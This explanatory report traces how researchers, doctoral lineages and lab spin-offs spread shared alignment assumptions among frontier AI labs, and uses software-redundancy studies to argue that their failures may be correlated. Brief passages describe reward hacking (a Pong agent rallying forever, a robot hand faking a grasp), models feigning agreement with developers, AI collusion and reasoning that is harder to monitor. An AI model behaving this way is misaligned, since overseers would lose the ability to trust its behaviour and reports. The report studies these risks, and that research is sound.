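# Researcher movement between frontier AI labs and the spread of shared ideas about alignment

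## How people and ideas move between AI labs, and what independence means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them for customers and staff. The labs employ researchers who work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Many of these researchers trained in the same university groups or worked for the same earlier employers, and former staff of the older labs founded several of the newer ones. Researchers who change jobs take their ideas about alignment with them. This can be good for safety, since a useful method reaches more models. It can also mean that companies that appear to be working on alignment separately are in effect making a single attempt, with the same blind spots.

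The labs describe their safety work in similar terms. Anthropic's *Alignment* page says the company's alignment team trains its model, Claude, to be helpful, honest and harmless, works out what persona the model should have, and tests its behavior under a broad range of circumstances. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the model well, then monitoring it and restricting its access in case the training failed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a comparable set of safeguards, from training and outside testing to monitoring after release.

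Most of this work builds on preference training. After the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, a language model is erratic and bad at following instructions. To make it usable, the developer has people judge which of its answers are better and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a variant, RLAIF, another AI model judges the answers, guided by a written list of principles. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that RLHF depends on the raters being able to recognize good work and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully.

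### What a researcher carries

A researcher who moves may bring tacit knowledge, which is know-how that has not been written down, such as which training settings fail. Rivals have a strong reason to hire for this knowledge because they cannot get it from published papers. But it does little to make two labs think alike, since they can share a trick for keeping a training run stable without being wrong about the same thing.

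A research agenda is a set of problems and a preferred way of attacking them. Outsiders can see it in papers and job titles, and a researcher can keep the same agenda through several employers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that during talks between OpenAI and the start-up Goodfire over a possible acquisition or partnership, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

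Background assumptions are harder to trace because the people who hold them take them for granted and don't argue for them. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes an unusually traceable case. Joe Carlsmith had led a team at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, described in an early summary as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He then left to help design Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave. These assumptions were written down before he moved, but most researchers leave no such record, so an outsider has to infer what they believed from what they went on to build.

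### Five candidate assumptions

A shared assumption, in the sense that matters for safety, is a belief about how alignment works that several labs rely on without each having tested it separately. Five beliefs are good candidates:

1. Preference judgments are a sound training signal.
2. Developers can train a written specification into a model.
3. Developers can improve alignment step by step on present models.
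4. AI will help do the alignment research.
5. Studying a model's internals will help make it safe.

They are only candidates, because the labs' documents give better evidence of reliance than of missing tests. There is some reason to suspect the tests are missing, since a pilot study of ten alignment papers in Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found no evidence that outsiders had repeated, audited or attacked the main result of any of them. This is weak evidence, because one person read only ten papers, and the true share of papers with such outside checks could be as high as 28% on Navaie's own confidence interval.

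The clearest similarity between labs is their step-by-step approach to safety. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump, so it initially held back its GPT-2 model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion. They rely on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not jump far if computing power and research effort grow gradually. They conclude that developers can find flawed assumptions by testing as they go, and that a safety method need not work on arbitrarily capable systems. One commentary, *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, calls the assumption "scary as all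 hell." Both companies qualify it. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and Shah and colleagues allow for very fast progress in calendar time. But both companies' plans still depend on there being no large jump.

OpenAI says it builds explicit policies and "case law" into training, and it publishes its Model Spec, the counterpart of Anthropic's constitution. It also concedes that no set of rules can capture all human values. Preference judgments have limits too. Shah and colleagues do not expect human overseers alone to keep up with systems more capable than themselves, so they plan to use AI in the judging, and OpenAI has used AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws. Both still treat these judgments as a useful signal and want to improve the judges.

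Recent results support the hope that AI will do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI agents devised training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks can already measure all ten failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about the rest of the work, such as deciding how far a test result applies to a much more capable model. They argue that human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed, and that training an agent on flawed judgments teaches it errors that reviewers will miss. They also expect the errors to be correlated,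 since the agents share weights and training data and the human researchers share biases.

Shah and colleagues list interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity, among the techniques that can strengthen other safeguards. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehavior and to catch it as it happens.

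### Why correlated failure matters

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail together from a shared cause. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A shared design assumption can likewise make several alignment methods fail together.

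Suppose two labs each rely on one method, and each method fails with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the failures: 0 if one failure carries no information about the other, 1 if the methods always fail or succeed together. Score each method 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. Each score has variance p(1 − p), so their covariance is r·p(1 − p). The probability that both scores are 1 is the product of the two separate probabilities plus that covariance:

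P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two alignment methods each fail with probability p = 0.1 and their failures are uncorrelated (r = 0), both fail 1% of the time. With a correlation of r = 0.5, both fail 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time, and once one has failed, the other fails with probability 55% instead of 10%. These numbers are illustrative; no one has measured p or r for a real lab's alignment method. Correlation increases the risk of joint failure by a larger factor when the methods are more reliable. With r = 0.5, joint failure is 5.5 times as likely as under independence at p = 0.1, and about fifty times as likely at p = 0.01.

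Independence does not help if harm follows whenever any one lab's method fails. The chance of at least one failure is 2p minus the chance that both fail, which in the same example is 19% for independent methods and 14.5% at r = 0.5, so variety makes harm slightly more likely. Variety helps when a working method can make up for a failed one, as when one lab's technique exposes a flaw in another's model or a lab whose method has failed switches to a rival's. The case for independent approaches therefore depends on failures leaving enough time to correct them.

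The same logic applies within a single lab to what OpenAI calls defense in depth, which means stacking safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai give the extreme cases. Ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. To see which extreme alignment is closer to, they checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early to feign agreement with its developers. They judge RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, are vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion between AI systems. Representation engineering, which reads and alters concepts in a model's internal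 activity, avoids most of them. Dung and Mai more or less acknowledge that their analysis rests on reasoning rather than experiments, and it gives no value for r. But it suggests that a lab that replaces human raters with AI raters gains little independence from a lab that keeps human raters.

### Separate teams, shared errors

Separate companies with separate staff may still make the same mistakes. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, a software method in which several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method works as intended only if the teams make different errors.

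Knight and Leveson tested that. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They had strict instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

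Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. One university's teaching could not explain the shared failures, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same error.

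They cautioned that the result might not extend beyond the one small program they used, but it has held up with AI coding agents as the programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave agents the original specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Redundancy still helped, since a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader test with twelve models and 224 problems, found that three-way votes delivered 43% of the reliability gain that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all three programs.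 Using different models therefore makes failures somewhat more independent, but far from fully so.

Applying this to alignment requires an analogy, since a training method is not a missile program. But the students were forbidden to discuss their work, while alignment researchers read each other's papers and hire each other's colleagues, so it is hard to see why the researchers' errors would be less alike than the students'. Direct measurement may not settle whether those errors are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The alignment failures people fear most are also too dangerous to measure by letting them happen.

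### What similarity can prove

The students in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes without talking to one another. So if two labs share an idea, that does not prove that someone who changed jobs carried it from one to the other.

Labs can come to share ideas about alignment without hiring each other's researchers. Ideas can spread through published papers. Lindsey, explaining why Anthropic wants better tools for reading a model's internal activity, cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic had also seen its own Claude Mythos 5.2 get much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and two teams that see their models change in the same way may well draw the same conclusion. As Dung and Mai note, RLHF makes a model more helpful and less likely to insult people, so a company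 selling a chatbot has a commercial reason to adopt it regardless of whom it employs.

A claim that a person carried an idea between labs needs evidence that these explanations would not also predict. It helps if the idea appears at the new lab after the person arrives and before anyone publishes it. Details that no paper contains, a first-hand account from someone involved, or a comparable lab that made no such hire and took a different approach would also help. The joint-failure formula does not depend on how an idea spread. An assumption that two labs took from the same paper raises r as much as one that a new employee brought, and restricting hiring would not stop labs from picking up assumptions from papers.

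## The universities and doctoral groups that trained frontier researchers

Researchers at two labs can think alike even if neither lab has hired from the other, because they may have trained in the same place. A doctoral student spends several years under an adviser, learning a set of methods and a sense of which problems are worth working on. If a few advisers had trained most of the people at frontier labs, some shared assumptions about alignment might come from those advisers' groups. However, the public data have more detail on universities than on advisers, and they cover whole companies, not just alignment teams.

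### Where lab staff studied

The most detailed public count of a lab's employees by university is for OpenAI. Mortensen (2024), on the blog of a software vendor, lists 192 employees who graduated from Stanford (13.0%), 167 from the University of California, Berkeley (11.3%), 107 from MIT (7.2%) and 89 from Carnegie Mellon (6.0%). Together these make up a bit more than a third of the total. The count includes any degree and any job, so a marketing manager with a Stanford bachelor's degree counts the same as a researcher with a Stanford doctorate. The total is also unclear, because the university percentages imply about 1,480 people, while Mortensen's breakdown by job function implies about 3,500. With the larger total, Stanford's share would be 5.5%.

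Other counts put the same universities near the top but differ in most other ways. Briefly's *New ranking* describes a chart from workforce.ai, a company that analyzes online professional profiles. The chart lists the same four universities in the same order but puts Stanford far ahead, and Briefly warns that the chart does not cover the whole workforce. Sánchez Baquedano (2025), in *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities*, uses figures from the data company Harmonic and attributes most of OpenAI's pipeline to Stanford and the University of California. In Mortensen's count, Stanford, Berkeley and UCLA together account for only 28.5%. Harmonic's top ten are all American, while Mortensen ranks Oxford tenth.

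All of these counts go out of date quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the firm Zeki Data finding that OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by roughly 97% a year since 2022. If the whole company grew at that rate, the people Mortensen counted in December 2024 would be about a third of the staff by August 2026, even if none had left.

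Graduates of famous universities are common throughout American technology, so OpenAI's figures need a baseline. *The Unicorn Founder Board* (Strebulaev, 2026) records the universities attended by 4,485 founders of American "unicorns", start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars.

| University | OpenAI staff, 2024 (Mortensen) | US unicorn founders, 2026 (Strebulaev) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 13.0% | 9.9% |
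| Berkeley | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| MIT | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Harvard | 4.8% | 7.2% |

Stanford's lead at OpenAI is therefore fairly ordinary for the industry. Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon are unusual. Their shares of OpenAI employees are two and a half times and four times their shares of unicorn founders, respectively, and both have large, long-established AI faculties. The comparison is loose because employees and founders are different groups. But if the base for the OpenAI figures is wrong, all five would shift in proportion, and Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon would still stand out.

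AI researchers as a whole train at a much wider range of institutions. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that public universities train most of the people who earn AI-relevant doctorates in the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings. Peking University ranked first among institutions and South Korea's KAIST ranked third. Google had ranked first in 2022. About 57% of the authors examined had earned their first degree in China, and the leading European universities, ETH Zurich and Oxford, had dropped out of the top ranking. Many conference authors never work at a frontier lab, and a lab that publishes less will fall in such a ranking regardless of the quality of its staff. Still, the labs could recruit from a much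 broader range of research traditions than OpenAI's staff lists suggest they do.

### The move from universities to industry

The preference for a few universities is older than the current boom. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, reconstructed researchers' careers from the affiliations on 786,118 AI papers published from 2000 to 2020. They kept the 60,701 researchers they could follow for at least five years. About 89% had stayed in universities or other public institutions, 3% had always worked in industry, and 8% had moved from public institutions to industry.

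A quarter of the AI researchers who left one of the five top-ranked universities for another employer went to a company. The share was smaller at lower-ranked universities. Google hired the most, in many cases more than a tenth of the researchers who went from a leading university into industry. Facebook's share grew quickly after 2015.

Jurowetzki and colleagues also modeled what made an academic more likely to leave for a company in a given year. With only basic controls, publishing on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, raised that chance by about 76%. The figure dropped to about 19% once the model included citations, output and co-authors, so companies seem to have wanted deep-learning researchers largely because they were well cited. The people who moved also tended to be early in their careers. The method misses moves by researchers who stopped publishing when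 they joined a company, and the data end before ChatGPT.

Professors are also leaving universities for AI companies. 张's summary of reporting by The Information, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, names Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July 2026, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind on leave in March. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, expects most colleagues who take such leave to stay in industry, where they have far more computing power. This matters for alignment because a university group can spend years on an approach that no company has a reason to fund, and when the group's adviser leaves, new students may have nobody to learn it from.

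### Tracing the founders

No public dataset lists the doctoral advisers of frontier-lab staff, so the table below uses a sample of company founders. It covers at least one founder each from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and two start-ups led by former OpenAI staff, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton's current PhD and master's students*, an old page from Hinton's website, gives Jimmy Ba's supervisor, and Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Dario Amodei* gives Amodei's two supervisors.

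| Founder | Company | Doctorate | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence | Toronto, 2013 | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Jimmy Ba | xAI | Toronto | Geoffrey Hinton |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, Thinking Machines | Berkeley | Pieter Abbeel |
| Wojciech Zaremba | OpenAI | New York University, 2016 | Yann LeCun, Rob Fergus |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Princeton, 2011 | William Bialek, Michael Berry |

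Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is the only adviser to appear twice. The companies have more founders in common than advisers. Sutskever, Schulman and Elon Musk, who has no doctorate, all co-founded OpenAI. Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, Schulman co-founded Thinking Machines, and Musk founded xAI.

Hinton's reach is much wider if the count includes people one step removed. LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group. So was Max Welling, who supervised another OpenAI founder, Durk Kingma, in Amsterdam. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former doctoral student of Hinton's, taught Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese lab Moonshot. The only other student on the page that lists Ba is Cem Anil, who later worked at Anthropic. But for decades few groups worked on neural networks, so two people in the field were quite likely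 to share a teacher or a teacher's teacher, and such distant ties are weak evidence of what anyone believes.

The five companies have about three dozen founders, and including the rest would add more variety in where they trained, as well as more Toronto graduates. For example, Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI earned his doctorate at Stanford under Fei-Fei Li, while Yuhuai Wu and Guodong Zhang of xAI earned theirs at Toronto.

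Neither Stuart Russell at Berkeley nor Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta advised anyone in the table, but both influenced the labs through other people. In 2016 Russell and colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley safety research center whose faculty includes Abbeel. Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, earned a doctorate there. Sutton supervised David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. Nolan reports that Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence. Alberta would look more important if the sample included DeepMind's senior researchers.

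Several Anthropic founders came from outside computer science. The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026) profiles Dario Amodei's years as a physics student, which ended in a thesis on how circuits of living neurons behave collectively. He then worked at Stanford's medical school, using mass spectrometry to study the proteins in cells. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei*, he and another founder, the physicist Jared Kaplan, held its fellowship for doctoral students, a connection that wouldn't appear in a list of their advisers. A third founder, Sam McCandlish, also has a physics doctorate.

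*Nền tảng học vấn của 7 tỷ phú sáng lập Anthropic* (VnExpress, 2026), a Vietnamese article on the education of Anthropic's founders, covers seven people, three of whom have doctorates. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) also calls Ben Mann a co-founder, so the number of founders is open to argument. Chris Olah, who leads much of Anthropic's interpretability research, has no degree, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman left university early. Safety fellowships now offer another way into the labs without a doctorate.

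The founders of these five companies are a poor guide to the researchers they employ. Zeki's analysis covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, several hundred times the number of founders. Founders also need investors, and a famous adviser or former employer helps attract them. Most of these founders trained before 2017, when students who wanted to work on neural networks had fewer groups to choose from. These differences probably make the founders look more closely connected than their employees.

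### What an adviser passes on

Hinton's group offers the best evidence that an adviser shapes careers. Salakhutdinov was thinking of quitting AI in 2004 when Hinton offered him a place on a project to train neural networks in a new way. The University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation*, which traces links between Hinton and researchers around the world, recounts how Hinton and two students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, won an image-recognition contest with a neural network in 2012. The three formed a company, which Google bought for $44 million in 2013. Sutskever therefore moved from his doctorate to Google with his adviser, rather than through the ordinary job market.

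Students can apply an adviser's methods to very different problems. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students* lists early theses on speech recognition, computer vision, everyday reasoning and the effects of brain damage. These theses shared a computational approach, which students could use without holding any particular view about where AI was heading.

Beliefs about risk seem to pass from supervisor to trainee much less reliably. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and has since called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sutskever also takes the danger seriously, but he disagrees with Hinton about whether anyone should build superintelligence, and he co-founded a company whose stated purpose is to build it safely. LeCun, Hinton's former postdoctoral researcher, has for years dismissed the idea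 that AI threatens human existence. Sutskever finished his doctorate ten years before Hinton's public warning, so Hinton's present views are very unlikely to have been part of his training.

Students break with their advisers over method too. Hinton's own adviser, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, favored symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules into a system, but Hinton worked on neural networks anyway. LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but his former student Zaremba went on to lead teams working on OpenAI's GPT models. By contrast, Silver and his adviser, Sutton, published an essay in 2025 arguing that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, and Silver's company is pursuing that idea. But Sutton may have attracted a like-minded student rather than produced one, since the two chose to work together.

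The examples of a few well-known people show that a researcher's view of alignment cannot be inferred from who advised them. There are too few examples to show how often students come to share an adviser's beliefs, and public disagreements get more attention than quiet agreement.

Doctoral training more plausibly affects alignment through shared tools. At Berkeley, Schulman and colleagues, including Abbeel, developed trust region policy optimization, a training method that limits how far each update can change a system's behavior. At OpenAI, Schulman led the work on a simpler successor, proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI then used for the last step of RLHF. There, the algorithm trains the system to score higher on the reward model, whether or not that score reflects what people want. Two researchers who disagree completely about the dangers of AI can both use it this way, and both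 then depend on preference judgments being a sound training signal. They need not have shared an adviser, because anyone could adopt the method from the paper Schulman and colleagues published.

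## The labs founded by former Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI staff

People who leave a lab to start another may bring colleagues, unwritten know-how, and firm views about what their old employer got wrong, as well as its published methods. Economists call a new company a spin-off when its founders come from an existing company in the same industry. Several of the best-known AI labs are spin-offs, and their origins trace back to two research groups at Google. Google Brain began inside the company, while DeepMind was an independent London lab until Google bought it in 2014. Google merged the two in 2023.

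| Company | Start | Founders who came from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Ilya Sutskever (Google) |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown and others (OpenAI) |
| xAI | March 2023 | Elon Musk (OpenAI), Igor Babuschkin (DeepMind, OpenAI), Toby Pohlen (DeepMind) |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy (OpenAI) |
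| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph and others (OpenAI) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | David Silver, later joined by four former colleagues (DeepMind) |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le (Google DeepMind) |

OpenAI is only partly a spin-off, since most of its founders came from elsewhere.

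### Why the founders left

OpenAI began as an attempt to beat Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." His message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement," but the emails are more about who would control the technology. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

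Researchers could earn more at established labs than at OpenAI. Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and OpenAI raised its founders' salaries by $100,000, to $275,000. Wojciech Zaremba had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI (2015) promised that the non-profit would encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that in the meantime, sharing everything helped with recruitment.

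The split that produced Anthropic was a quarrel over power and credit as well as safety, the reason usually given. OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure warmly and expected the new project to do less product development and more research. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a 2021 Financial Times report that traced the break to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Hagey gives the most detailed account in *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, drawing on interviews with current and former employees of both companies. Hagey reports that Amodei considered quitting in 2017 because colleagues had discussed selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Later he fought to keep Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, off the language-model project, and he resented what he saw as too little recognition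 for his own work. When Altman asked him to stay in 2020, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

In the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that disagreements over safety were real but "not sufficient to leave," and that a loss of trust in the leadership's honesty made staying impossible. His sister Daniela prefers to say that the founders were "running towards something" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Both now run a rival to OpenAI and have an interest in how their departure is seen. Hagey describes a memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI, which is better evidence because it predates the rivalry. In it, he distinguished companies that sell products from companies that work for the public good through safety research and similar activities, and recommended a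 mix of 25% the first and 75% the second.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman, and Anthropic's leaders at first expressed "excitement" about merging the two companies, according to Sutskever's testimony, which Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. If Sutskever remembers correctly, the obstacle to working together had been who was in charge, not how to align a model.

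OpenAI says that Musk also left over control, after he sought majority ownership and full control of a proposed for-profit arm in 2017 and did not get them. It published this account during a court case in which Musk argues that the company abandoned its charitable purpose. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and five years later started xAI with a different public aim, to understand the universe.

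Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. They had jointly led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Sutskever instead wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial," in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist and Co-Founder Is Leaving the Company*. A month later he announced Safe Superintelligence, a company that would build only a safe superintelligence and ignore short-term commercial pressure. His polite farewell is weak evidence that he had no complaint, because he had supported Altman's dismissal six months before leaving and later testified that he had told the independent directors that Altman lied to his executives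 and set them against each other.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration. She did not cite a disagreement over safety. By the time she unveiled Thinking Machines the following February, she had hired about 20 people from OpenAI. She then had trouble keeping her team because of the money on offer elsewhere, and several of them returned to OpenAI.

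The departures from Google in 2026 had more to do with research. A friend of David Silver's registered Ineffable Intelligence in London in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). The company aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from its lawyers, Cooley. Most frontier labs, including DeepMind, start by training a model on human writing. Staff who spoke to Nolan about the wider departures mentioned pay, morale and Google's position in the race, and one former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab ended up building products. Nobody has linked that complaint to Silver, but it fits a founder who wanted to pursue a different approach.

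Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start it with several senior researchers in August 2026, on the same day that Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) calls it a "sweeping rupture," but the timing doesn't establish why they left. Two of those researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, had written an influential paper on machine translation with Sutskever at Google in 2014. Sutskever left for OpenAI a year later, while Vinyals and Le stayed at Google for more than a decade.

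### The 2017 preference paper

The main alignment method in use today came from a collaboration between two rival labs. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, which somebody has to write as a formula. It isn't clear how to write one for scrambling an egg, but people can recognize a well-scrambled egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to learn the formula from people's judgments.

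Their system repeatedly shows a person two clips of its own behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. The reward model, a neural network, gives each moment a score and adds up the scores over the clip. If the totals for the two clips are R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the person's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the system learns to behave in ways that earn a high predicted reward, which produces new clips for the person to judge. Because people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a tenth of choices were random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

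On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method needed 700 comparisons to nearly match a system trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward formula for the same trick took two hours and gave a less elegant flip.

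Christiano and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the basic approach of learning from preferences, but they made it cheap enough to use with large neural networks. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. For an Atari game, the labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost $25.

Both labs knew that the method could go wrong. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, report that when people stopped giving feedback too early, a system playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win. OpenAI reported that a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The team fixed that by drawing lines on the screen to help people judge depth. The two labs therefore came to believe at the same time that preference judgments are a sound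 training signal, and both had early examples of how that signal could fail.

### Where the authors went

| Author | Lab in 2017 | Later employers |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center, US AI Safety Institute |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI (2021), Anthropic (2024) |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI | Google Brain, OpenAI again, Anthropic |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | Published again from DeepMind in 2018 |
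| Shane Legg | DeepMind | Stayed at DeepMind, which he co-founded |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Anthropic |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had six authors, three of whom later worked at Anthropic, which did not exist when the paper came out. By the middle of 2024 none of the six worked at OpenAI, but OpenAI still used their method. Researchers who move bring ideas to their new lab, and their old lab keeps those ideas too, so each move tends to make the two labs more alike.

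Leike, Legg and Amodei published a follow-up to their 2017 work in 2018, on Atari games, with three others, including Toby Pohlen, who later co-founded xAI. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Amodei and Christiano used human preferences to train a language model to summarize text. In 2022 Christiano, Leike, Schulman and others used the method to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions in general. That year Anthropic also trained its first assistants on human preferences, and DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow the same way. Meta followed with Llama 2 in 2023, and xAI tuned its first Grok model on feedback from people and from an earlier model.

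Meta had employed none of the six authors but could learn the method from published papers, and presumably Anthropic could have too. Amodei's and Brown's careers may explain why Anthropic was quick to use preference training, but they aren't needed to explain why it uses the method.

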